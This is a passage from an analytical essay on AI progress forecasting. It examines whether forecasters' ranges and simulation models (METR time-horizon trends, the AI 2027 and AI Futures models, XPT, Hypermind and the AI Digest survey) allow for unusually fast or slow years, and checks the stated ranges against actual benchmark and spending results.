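However, the bias may not be persistent. The analyst later attributed the largest compute misses to a spike in GPU prices, which probably came from pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners, so the misses look like the effect of one bad year on several questions. One such shock is not enough to tell whether forecasters are always too optimistic or give ranges that leave out bad years.

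### The XPT spending forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles and made their last updates by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hadshar, in a comparison written with the institute, reports that the median forecast for 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, and $60 million among experts.

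Developers rarely publish such costs, so the outcome has to be estimated. Epoch AI put the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million, based on a tentative guess about GPT-4. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters' median was too low by a factor of at least 1.7, because the record could not have fallen in 2024. According to Epoch AI, training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year. One year of growth at that rate would put the 2024 figure near $210 million, six times the superforecasters' median and more than three times the experts'.

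Both groups' central forecasts were therefore probably too low, and the superforecasters' almost certainly was. Hadshar's comparison gives only medians for the 2024 forecasts in dollars, so it doesn't show whether the spread was also too small. A forecast with a 95th percentile above roughly $210 million would probably have included the outcome in its range.

In explaining their forecasts, some teams argued that the cost of the largest runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. One calculated that an experiment in 2021 would have had to cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion to stay on the earlier trend, while OpenAI's GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Another expected GPT-4 to be not much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, because training data was short. These teams were right that the earlier trend had failed, but they mistook a flat stretch for the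 new trend, when any record that moves in steps has flat stretches.

The forecasts for 2050 implied very slow growth in spending. Hadshar compared the 2024 and 2050 forecasts at the 5th percentile and again at the 95th, which gave growth of 6.4% to 11% a year for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts. At the superforecasters' rates, spending would rise 5- to 15-fold over 26 years. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, it would rise 15-fold in a little over two years. The 2050 forecasts could still turn out right if spending grows quickly and then levels off, but the average rate would then be a very poor guide to growth in any particular year.

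### Growth ranges in the Direct Approach model

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023, estimates when developers will be able to train AI with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution. One of its inputs is the yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs, which originally had an 80% range of 34% to 91%. In October 2023, Epoch AI changed that range to 146% to 246%.

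The bottom of the new range is well above the top of the old one, although spending had not changed abruptly in those five months. Epoch AI had switched from the trend for the very largest runs to the trend for all significant runs. Chatfield described this kind of uncertainty about model choice, and neither range allowed for it.

Growth of 3.5-fold a year in training costs is an annual increase of 250%, which is just above the new range and more than eight standard deviations above the centre of the old one. The model represented the old range as a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3%. That range was narrow, but its main fault was that it was centred too low, because widening it enough to include 250% would have made it useless. The comparison is an imperfect test because the 3.5-fold estimate probably includes some years before the forecast.

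Changing the model's central estimate left its paths just as smooth. Each simulation draws one growth rate for spending and applies it every year, until spending approaches a limit set by the size of the world economy. It treats algorithmic progress the same way. As in ensemble A, some paths grow faster than others, but growth does not swing from year to year within a path. No path could include spending that triples in one year and rises by 60% in the next, as spending on AI chips did in 2024 and 2025.

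## Do trend lines and simulation models contain good and bad years?

Smooth paths like those in the Direct Approach model are common in forecasts of AI capability. Some forecasters extend a line fitted to past results and others simulate thousands of possible futures, but the pace along each path is usually constant or changes gradually. The published ranges come from kinds of uncertainty other than year-to-year swings, which vary between forecasts.

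### METR's trend line

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted the equation

log(time horizon) = α + β × release date

to METR's results for frontier models released between 2019 and 2025. The slope β corresponds to one doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many random resamples of the data to see how much the answer changes. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task.

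The interval therefore covers luck in the choice of tasks and in the attempts, but not the scatter of AI models around the line, because every round uses the same models. Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any one model's time horizon, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves all the horizons up or down together.

The interval is equivalent to 1.5 to 2.2 doublings per year. As a range for the next year's progress, it would have missed three of the six yearly gains in METR's original record: 0 in 2021, 3.8 in 2023 and 2.9 in 2025.

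To forecast when AI will reach a one-month time horizon (167 working hours), Kwa and colleagues also resampled the AI models, varied the settings of the curve fit and added random errors to the human completion times. Their central date is mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They warn that this interval leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between their tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty.

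Unlike METR's main bootstrap, *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, resamples the AI models, 10,000 times, and leaves out uncertainty about the tasks. How unevenly models have arrived affects its range only through the slope of the trend line. A slow year in the data makes some of the lines flatter and others steeper, but each line then continues at a constant rate.

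### A three-year forecast from the capability index

Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 capability units a year to October 2028. They converted the result to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

A short calculation suggests that this range includes only uncertainty about the slope. Three years of growth at 0.45 units a year, the bottom of their interval for the slope, would raise GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 4.00. Growth at 0.67 units a year, the top of the interval, would raise it to 4.66. Their conversion formula turns those scores into 2.6 and 30 weeks, counting all 168 hours in a week.

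It leaves out conversion errors, even though the formula explains only 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizon. It also leaves out year-to-year variation in progress. If yearly gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points, as they did from 2022 to 2025, including this variation would make the interval for the 2028 capability score nearly twice as wide.

### Four curves that fit the same data

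A wider range around a trend line still assumes that the line has the right shape. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, tests that assumption with a Bayesian model, which combines prior assumptions with data to give a probability distribution for each unknown quantity. The model estimates the AI models' abilities, task difficulty and the trend in ability together, and allows tasks that take people the same time to differ in difficulty.

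The author tried four shapes for the trend. A linear rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon. The quadratic and power-law curves bend upwards, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fit about equally well. Their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them, and their predicted success rates were almost equally well calibrated. The forecasts were much further apart:

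| Trend in ability | One-month horizon, mean date and 95% interval | 125-year horizon, mean date and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
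| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

For the one-month horizon, switching from the linear to the quadratic curve moves the mean date by 10 months, which is less than the 14-month width of the linear interval. For the 125-year horizon, the same switch moves the mean date by 31 months, to a year and a half before the linear interval begins. A range that allowed for both curves at that horizon would run from July 2028 to October 2033, more than twice the width of the linear interval. Giving the saturating curve even a 5% chance would leave a 95% interval with no upper end, because more than 2.5% of the simulated paths would never reach the horizon.

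The data also provide little information about the most extreme shape, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. When the author tried this curve, the estimated date hardly moved from the prior assumption.

Even within each curve, the author considers the intervals too narrow, because the analysis treats all the human completion times as known, even though METR only estimated some of them. A statistician who works with METR commented that, as far as he recalled, only about 60% of such estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time for tasks that had both.

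The definition of success adds more uncertainty. An 80% success rate can mean an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% chance of completing a random task of that length. The second is harder to achieve because some tasks are very difficult. Under the linear trend, AI models reach a one-month horizon in February 2029 by the first definition and in October 2030 by the second. The size of this gap is disputed, since the METR statistician's own statistical model gave much longer 80% horizons for recent AI models than the reanalysis did.

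The reanalysis also assumes that average difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and fitted a flexible curve to results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time elsewhere. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

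Uneven task difficulty could explain some of the variation in the yearly record. In METR's original data, the best models passed through the easy stretch mainly in 2023 and 2024, so part of the exceptional gain in 2023 may have come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in AI. If so, a forecaster who simulated future years with the same variability would exaggerate the swings, at least for horizons well above 30 minutes.

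### Growth that follows computing power

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, let the rate of growth change over time for a specific reason. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and compute spent on experiments determines how fast the algorithms improve. Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive

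future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth.

Halving the growth of compute would therefore halve the growth of time horizon. OpenAI's own projection of its spending implies slower growth in compute from about 2028. With that projection, the equation gives a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and one at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies.

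Whitfill and colleagues tested the central assumption on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon within the families, with some levelling off at the top, but they don't consider this decisive. Their model also assumes that AI research labour alone can't drive an acceleration.

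Their main forecasts are single lines with no probabilities attached, so there are no ranges to check against outcomes. The equation could produce good and bad years if someone supplied an uneven path for compute, and Whitfill and colleagues offer a web tool that accepts any path. But compute may not explain much of the unevenness so far. OpenAI's computing power grew by about the same factor in 2024 as in 2025. If its research compute did too, the equation would give equal horizon growth in both years, while METR's original record shows 2.2 doublings in 2024 and 2.9 in 2025. That difference is small enough to be measurement error.

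The equation also assumes that extra compute takes effect immediately. But companies need time to run experiments and train models, so a burst of spending in one year might not raise the time horizon until the next.

### The AI 2027 model

*AI 2027* is a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress, published in April 2025. In the accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when a company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two models extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches the level such a system would need. Lifland used these inputs:

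| Input | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None (fixed) |
| Horizon needed | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Initial doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Extra time to reach the required cost and speed | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Gap between internal and public models | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

Lifland also gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each would take 10% more. AI's growing contribution to research then speeds up progress in all three cases.

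Each simulation draws its uncertain inputs once, at the start, then moves forward a day at a time with no further random draws. So a path can speed up or slow down steadily, but it cannot have a bad year and then a good one. One of the modellers later wrote that faster-than-exponential growth should ideally have had some chance of starting after each doubling, instead of only at the start, but that there had not been time to build this in.

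Even so, the model gave a wide range of dates. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2025 to 2039, with a median of 2027. Changing the doubling time alone can move the date by nearly nine years, even if no year is unusual. Going from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of 10 working years takes about 16.3 doublings, which would finish in August 2028 at a constant 2.5 months each, or in mid-2037 at 9 months each. These dates leave out AI's contribution to research and the last two inputs in the table.

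The range for the first year is also wide. Doubling times of 2.5 and 9 months correspond to 4.8 and 1.3 doublings a year, and five of the six yearly gains in METR's original record fall between those rates. The model therefore resembles the earlier ensemble A in that its range for a single year is reasonable, but its paths have no year-to-year variability.

The fixed inputs cause a different problem. A critic pointed out that METR's measurements have wide error bars, yet every simulation starts from exactly 15 minutes, and that the 10% change in doubling time is also fixed. The second choice removes much of the uncertainty that Lifland had put into another input, as a calculation with the central doubling time shows:

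| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Time at a constant 4.5 months each | Time if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.4 | 42 months | 28 months |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 months | 41 months |

Uncertainty about the horizon needed spreads the dates over more than five years if the doubling time is constant, but over only 13 months if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. With that shortening, any horizon, however long, is reached within 45 months, because the doubling times (4.5 months, 4.05, 3.65 and so on) add up to 45. Lifland later added uncertainty about the 10% figure in an updated version, which had a median of 2029 and an 80% interval of 2026 to 2052.

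In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the modellers agreed that many different curves fit the past data and lead to different conclusions, but defended giving substantial weight to faster-than-exponential growth. They reported that corrections and improvements, many of them prompted by critics, had moved the median date for a superhuman coder with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. One coding error accounted for nine months of the change in the median. A simulated range cannot allow for mistakes in its own code, so forecasters have to add that uncertainty by judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic used judgement to adjust for factors outside the model, and Lifland's adjusted forecast in April 2025 had a median of 2030 and a 90th percentile after 2050.

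### The AI Futures Model

The same group replaced this model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a simulation that still relies on METR's time horizon but ties the horizon's growth to effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with algorithmic improvements. Growth can slow as companies run into limits on chips, investment or staff, and can speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The pace of progress therefore changes within a simulated path, for reasons the modellers specify.

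Those are gradual changes, not random good and bad years. According to the announcement, the simulations use different parameter settings, which suggests one draw per run, as in the older model. The announcement does not specify whether any parameter also varies randomly within a run. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, asks whether to give new research paradigms a percentage chance each year of changing the slope, which would let a simulated trend break in an unpredictable year.

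The new model's median for full automation of coding was late 2030 with Lifland's parameters. Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and raised the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. In Kokotajlo's version, replacing faster-than-exponential growth with exponential growth delayed the date by five years, to 2034. Keeping exponential growth but using the recent doubling time of about four months gave a date of 2030.

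According to the announcement, the redesign changed the group's views more than the new data since April did. It moved the median date for a comparable milestone three to five years later, and about two of those years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. In the Bayesian reanalysis, too, changing the model moved the forecast more than several months of evidence did.

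### A forecast for November 2025

Claude Opus 4.5 provides a simple test of METR's trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the first version of their paper, put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. Anthropic had released that model in February 2025. Rounding the starting value up to an hour favours the forecast, which for late November, nine months later, is

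60 × 2^(9/7) = 146 minutes,

or just under 2.5 hours. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, at 289 minutes on its old tasks, with a 95% interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. On the new tasks the result was 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. Progress over the nine months was therefore about one doubling more than the trend predicted.

Measurement error could explain the whole miss on the old tasks, because 146 minutes is inside the interval for those tasks. It is a less likely explanation on the new tasks, because 146 minutes is below their interval, though the starting value comes from the old tasks.

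METR's confidence interval for the trend would have been a poor forecast range. Its ends, doubling times of 166 and 240 days, imply time horizons of 188 and 132 minutes, and the measured value was far above both.

But the miss doesn't show that the trend had changed. METR's five yearly gains up to 2024 had a standard deviation of about 1.4 doublings. If gains are independent over time, the standard deviation over nine months is about 1.2 doublings, which is more than the one-doubling miss. An 80% prediction interval based on that variability would have run from about one hour, the starting value, to 7 hours, and would have contained both measurements.

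A faster trend with a four-month doubling time fits just as well. It gives 285 minutes, almost exactly the value measured on the old tasks. A single observation cannot show whether progress over the nine months was unusually fast for the old trend or normal for a faster one.

The result also depends on which model is tested and which success rate is used. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record, and a test that ends just after a record tends to make progress look fast. In comments on the modellers' reply to titotal, readers noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released earlier that month, had seemed to put time horizons back on the seven-month trend. The AI Futures announcement reports that time horizons at an 80% success rate had grown more slowly than the AI 2027 model's central inputs implied, even though Opus 4.5 did well at 50%.

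More tests of this kind would help, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated by early 2026.

### Do yearly swings matter for long-run dates?

The models of AI 2027 and its successor are designed to estimate when AI will reach major milestones, and a modeller could reasonably argue that yearly swings matter little for that purpose. The reply to titotal makes the related argument that an imperfect model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. It compares the project to war games, which cannot predict the course of a war but leave planners better prepared. It also says that backcasts, which check a model against earlier years, are useful but not decisive, partly because METR's record is a single noisy trend.

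A rough calculation supports the argument that yearly swings add little to the uncertainty about dates. Suppose progress takes about six years to reach the 10-year horizon, and yearly gains vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.3 doublings, as in METR's original record. The total gain then has a standard deviation of about 3.2 doublings, or 14 months at 4.5 months per doubling. On their own, these swings would give an 80% range of about three years. Uncertainty about the doubling time already gives a range of nearly nine years, and including the swings widens it by only about half a year, because independent uncertainties combine by adding their squares.

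Year-to-year swings matter more once new results arrive, because how far a forecast should move after one year depends on how much individual years vary. Kokotajlo, for example, planned to update his forecast of when milestones will arrive using benchmark trends and a single year's growth in AI revenue.

Leaving out good and bad years barely changes the original range of dates, but it can make a forecaster overreact to the first surprising year. Someone using the AI 2027 inputs might expect about 2.7 doublings a year and then observe only one. If progress is steady on every simulated path and the measurement is accurate, the true doubling time must be 12 months, and the next 16 doublings will take 16 years. If yearly swings are instead about as large as the uncertainty in the average rate, which is roughly true of these inputs and METR's record, the best estimate falls only about halfway,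 to 1.8 or 1.9 doublings a year, and the next 16 doublings would take less than nine years.

Kokotajlo uses his judgement to avoid some of this. He thought the faster growth since 2024 probably came from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies could not sustain, and he expected growth to return towards its long-run average. Readers cannot work out from the model's range of dates alone how much of a fast year's growth to discount as temporary.

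## Did forecasters' stated ranges contain the results?

Human forecasters have often given ranges for benchmark scores at dates that have now passed. A forecaster who knows the current record and gives a range for the record one year later is also giving a range for that year's gain. Comparing these ranges with the results is therefore a fairly direct test of whether people allow for unusually fast and slow years.

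### Early surveys and prize forecasts

In 2016, researchers led by Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach a series of milestones. By 2023, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, only one outcome had contradicted the experts' 90% intervals. AI had not yet beaten humans at the video game Angry Birds. But the forecasts gave only a little information about which milestones AI would reach by then. Their Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities, was 0.21, while giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

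Forecasts of benchmark scores did worse. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published forecasts he had commissioned from the prediction platform Hypermind. Between 60 and 70 people predicted what the best score on each of four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The prize fund was $5,000 per benchmark. The table shows the first year's results.

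| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to mislead the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the combined forecast's 90% intervals, so coverage was two out of four.

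Hypermind's software may have caused part of the problem, because it limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the platform who later co-wrote the AI 2027 timelines model, thought there was a 40% chance that without the limit his MMLU range would have included the result. He had not reached the limit on MATH, and he was 90% sure the result would have been above his 95th percentile even without it.

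The MATH forecast of 12.7% was too low, but it would have been too high if Google had published Minerva a day later. Minerva scored 50.3%, and Google released it on 30 June 2022, the date the forecast was for. The previous record was about 7%. A range that allowed for the uncertain timing of this one release would have had to include both 7% and 50%.

The forecasters' central path for MATH was much smoother than the actual scores. It rose from 6.9% in 2021 to 12.7%, 21%, 31% and then 52% in 2025. Actual scores almost reached 52% in the first year and rose to 69.6% in the second. In log-odds, they gained 2.6 in the first year and 0.8 in the second. The forecast gain for the first year was 0.7, close to the actual gain in the second year but less than a third of the actual gain in the first.

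A year later, Steinhardt, Metaculus and Hypermind all had forecasts for June 2023. The results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus was similar and perhaps slightly better. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result but missed the MMLU result by a wide margin, even though its forecasts closed a month later than the others. At one point its median for MMLU was 72.5%, while Steinhardt calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. The other forecasts' success on MMLU suggests that Hypermind missed because its forecasters used the available information poorly, not because progress that year was unforeseeably fast.

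Metaculus forecasters also underestimated benchmark progress in Open Philanthropy's tournament, as described earlier. The largest surprises included scores on text and image benchmarks, and the analyst who reviewed the tournament did not regard them as near misses. Across all categories, the forecasts were better than a uniform distribution over the possible range on about 70% of questions. This is not necessarily a poor result. Some rolls of two dice give unlikely totals, so even a perfect forecast of their sum would beat a uniform distribution only two thirds of the time. The bias on benchmarks is therefore better evidence of a fault than the overall result. The analyst was about 80% confident that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmark progress up to 2023, but expected its forecasters to have learned from the experience.

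### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament (XPT) whose spending forecasts appeared earlier also asked about AI capability. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities that participants gave to four AI outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
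|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These appear to be the probabilities of progress at least as fast as what happened. If so, the experts' 80% ranges, which leave out 10% at each end, would have contained three of the four outcomes, and the superforecasters' only one. The experts' 90% ranges would have contained all four, and the superforecasters' three.

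All four outcomes were on the fast side of both groups' forecasts, which points to bias. The ranges for 2024 support that reading. For MATH and MMLU, the experts' 95th percentile was closer to their median than the superforecasters' was to theirs. But in August 2023, Metaculus gave the MATH record a 15% chance of passing the experts' 95th percentile in 2024 and a 25% chance of passing the superforecasters'. For MMLU, the chances were 30% and 50%. The experts' ranges looked less likely to be exceeded, despite being narrower, because their central forecasts were higher.

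Some of the superforecasters' early ranges left almost no room for progress. In the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above the score Minerva reached at about the same time. They raised their forecasts in the final stage. Some of them may have run out of time to take the new result into account, but their original range allowed little for a jump of that size.

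Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the combined forecasts did not outperform an algorithm that continued the current trend. This is weaker evidence for using trend lines to forecast AI than it seems, because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

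### The survey for 2025

The largest set of individual ranges with known results comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Respondents predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, as well as some other measures of AI's progress and impact.

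Respondents could also give an 80% range for each numerical answer. Epoch AI compared the forecasts with the results in an analysis written with the survey's organizers:

| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
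| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

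Across the five benchmarks, 557 of the 684 ranges (81%) contained the result, almost exactly the intended share. But these ranges cover only five results, all from the same year.

Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The coverage figure of 85.8% probably uses the old score, because the appendix containing it still lists 66.3%. The correction moved the result further from the median forecast of 60%, so the true coverage is probably lower. Pooled coverage would change little, though, and would still be about 79% if only 70% of the ranges contained the corrected score.

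The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, yet 70% of the ranges contained the result, so many of them must have been wide. The median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but only a slightly larger share of ranges contained that result, so many of those ranges were evidently either narrow or centred far from the median.

Some of the misses had little to do with the pace of AI progress. The survey listed the Cybench record as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. Some respondents also expected companies to withhold high cybersecurity scores because they might attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from the score of about 72% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model. That starting point was too high because the score counted the best of five attempts, while the survey's rules allowed only one.

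The results were imperfect too. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and untested models might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so its scores at the start and end of the year came from different tests.

Only 35% to 39% of those who answered each question gave a valid range, and they may also have been unusually careful. Most respondents had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. How often their ranges contained the results may not be typical of AI experts or of the public.

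The year 2025 was a fairly easy test of whether people allow for exceptional years, because the gain on the ECI was close to the average for 2022 to 2025. Someone whose range was wide enough for an ordinary year but too narrow for a year like 2024 could have had good coverage in this survey. The experts and superforecasters in the XPT faced a harder test, because their forecasts covered a period when the trend seems to have steepened.

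Revenue had a far less ordinary year, growing about 4.8-fold from its true level of around $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents extrapolated growth of two- to threefold. Part of the error came from the survey's starting value, which used an August figure for OpenAI, but threefold growth from the correct value would still have given only $19.2 billion. Only 57.7% of the 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share of any question. One case doesn't show that people always fail to allow for extreme years, but this kind of failure only shows up in such years.

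### How o3 changed the FrontierMath forecasts

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open. The best reported score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%, already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result of 40.7% before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. These must be percentage points, because a median 30% lower in relative terms would be above o3's score. The median therefore rose from roughly 10% to roughly 50%.

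The overall median of 40% was very close to the result, but it combined a group whose forecasts were much too low with one whose forecasts were somewhat too high, so its accuracy depended partly on how many people happened to answer before the announcement. The 76.5% coverage figure also combines the two groups, so it doesn't show how well either group judged its own uncertainty.

The later respondents had some reason to expect a large gain in 2025, since the score had just risen by more than 20 points within weeks. Over the following year it rose only about 17 points. The slowdown is partly due to a difference in measurement, because the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test and the final score from Epoch AI's. Measured from Epoch AI's best result for o3, 18.7%, the year's rise would be 22 points.

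Epoch AI's analysis describes the same overreaction by its own author, who predicted in May 2025 that the score would clearly pass 50% by the end of the year. The author still thinks a forecast of 75% would not have been unreasonable at the time. One argument for it was that about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most of those would score close to 75%. The author now thinks that these levels do not neatly separate the problems AI can solve from those it cannot, and that o3's sudden gain influenced the forecast too much.

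A Metaculus version of the same question, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, had 22 forecasters and a latest estimate of 42.4%. This is also close to the result, but Metaculus forecasters can update their estimates as new scores arrive, and an estimate from late in the year would be much easier to get right than one from January.

Forecasters needed ranges that allowed for a large jump before o3 was announced and for slower progress afterwards. In early December 2024, a forecaster with a median of 10% and no knowledge of o3 could have given an 80% range of, say, 3% to 45%, which would have contained the result. Someone who moved to a median of 50% after the announcement could have included the result with a range of 30% to 75%. Neither would have needed to predict which year the jump would come.

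### Ranges that could not all be right

Another set of ranges from the same months looks much worse. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers to make 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, with 90% intervals. One question was what percentage of contestants in a major programming contest the best publicly available AI system would beat.

An analyst can detect overconfidence in such answers before anyone knows the result. For each possible result from 0% to 100%, the analyst counts the share of intervals that contain it. The highest of these shares is an upper limit on coverage. If it is well below 90%, many of the intervals will be wrong whatever the result.

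Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) found that at most half of the respondents could be right on the programming question, because many gave very narrow intervals. Carlini reports consistent overconfidence across all the questions, but the limit of one half applies only to the programming question.

Calibrated forecasters can all miss the same outcome, so a low limit on a single question doesn't quite prove overconfidence. Because they cannot keep missing on question after question, consistent misses are stronger evidence than the striking figure for one contest.

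The AI Digest survey passed this test easily on most of its benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, 87% of the ranges contained the actual result, against a target of 80%. Several differences between the two surveys could explain the contrast. The AI Digest asked for 80% ranges about one year ahead and gave respondents a starting score. Carlini asked for 90% ranges two or more years ahead, when opinions about the direction of AI have more effect on the answer. The AI Digest also let respondents skip the ranges, which may have removed some of the careless ones.

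Differences of opinion had a smaller effect on the AI Digest forecasts. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was small and not statistically significant.

### Individual ranges and combined forecasts

"The experts' range" can mean several things, and confusing them can make a group look much more or less certain than it is. Suppose one forecaster expects a benchmark score of 40% and another expects 60%, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 points. Their 80% ranges are about 27% to 53% and 47% to 73%.

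- **Disagreement** is the difference between their central forecasts, 40 and 60. It says nothing about how uncertain either person is.
- **A typical individual range** is about 26 points wide. Averaging the two lower ends and the two upper ends gives a range from 37 to 63, which is no wider than before and leaves out the disagreement.
- **A pooled distribution** gives each person's whole distribution equal weight. Its 80% range runs from about 31.5 to 68.5, because it includes both individual uncertainty and disagreement.

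The variance of the pooled distribution is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the central forecasts. Here that is 100 + 100, so the pooled standard deviation is 14.1 points.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) separates each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. The panel, known as LEAP, sends monthly surveys to 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organizations, and asks for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles on numerical questions. Averaged over the questions that allow ranges, individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement 51%.

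Those shares have a consequence that holds before any results arrive. If cᵢ is each person's central forecast, c̄ is their average and y is the eventual result, then

average of (y − cᵢ)² = (y − c̄)² + variance of the cᵢ.

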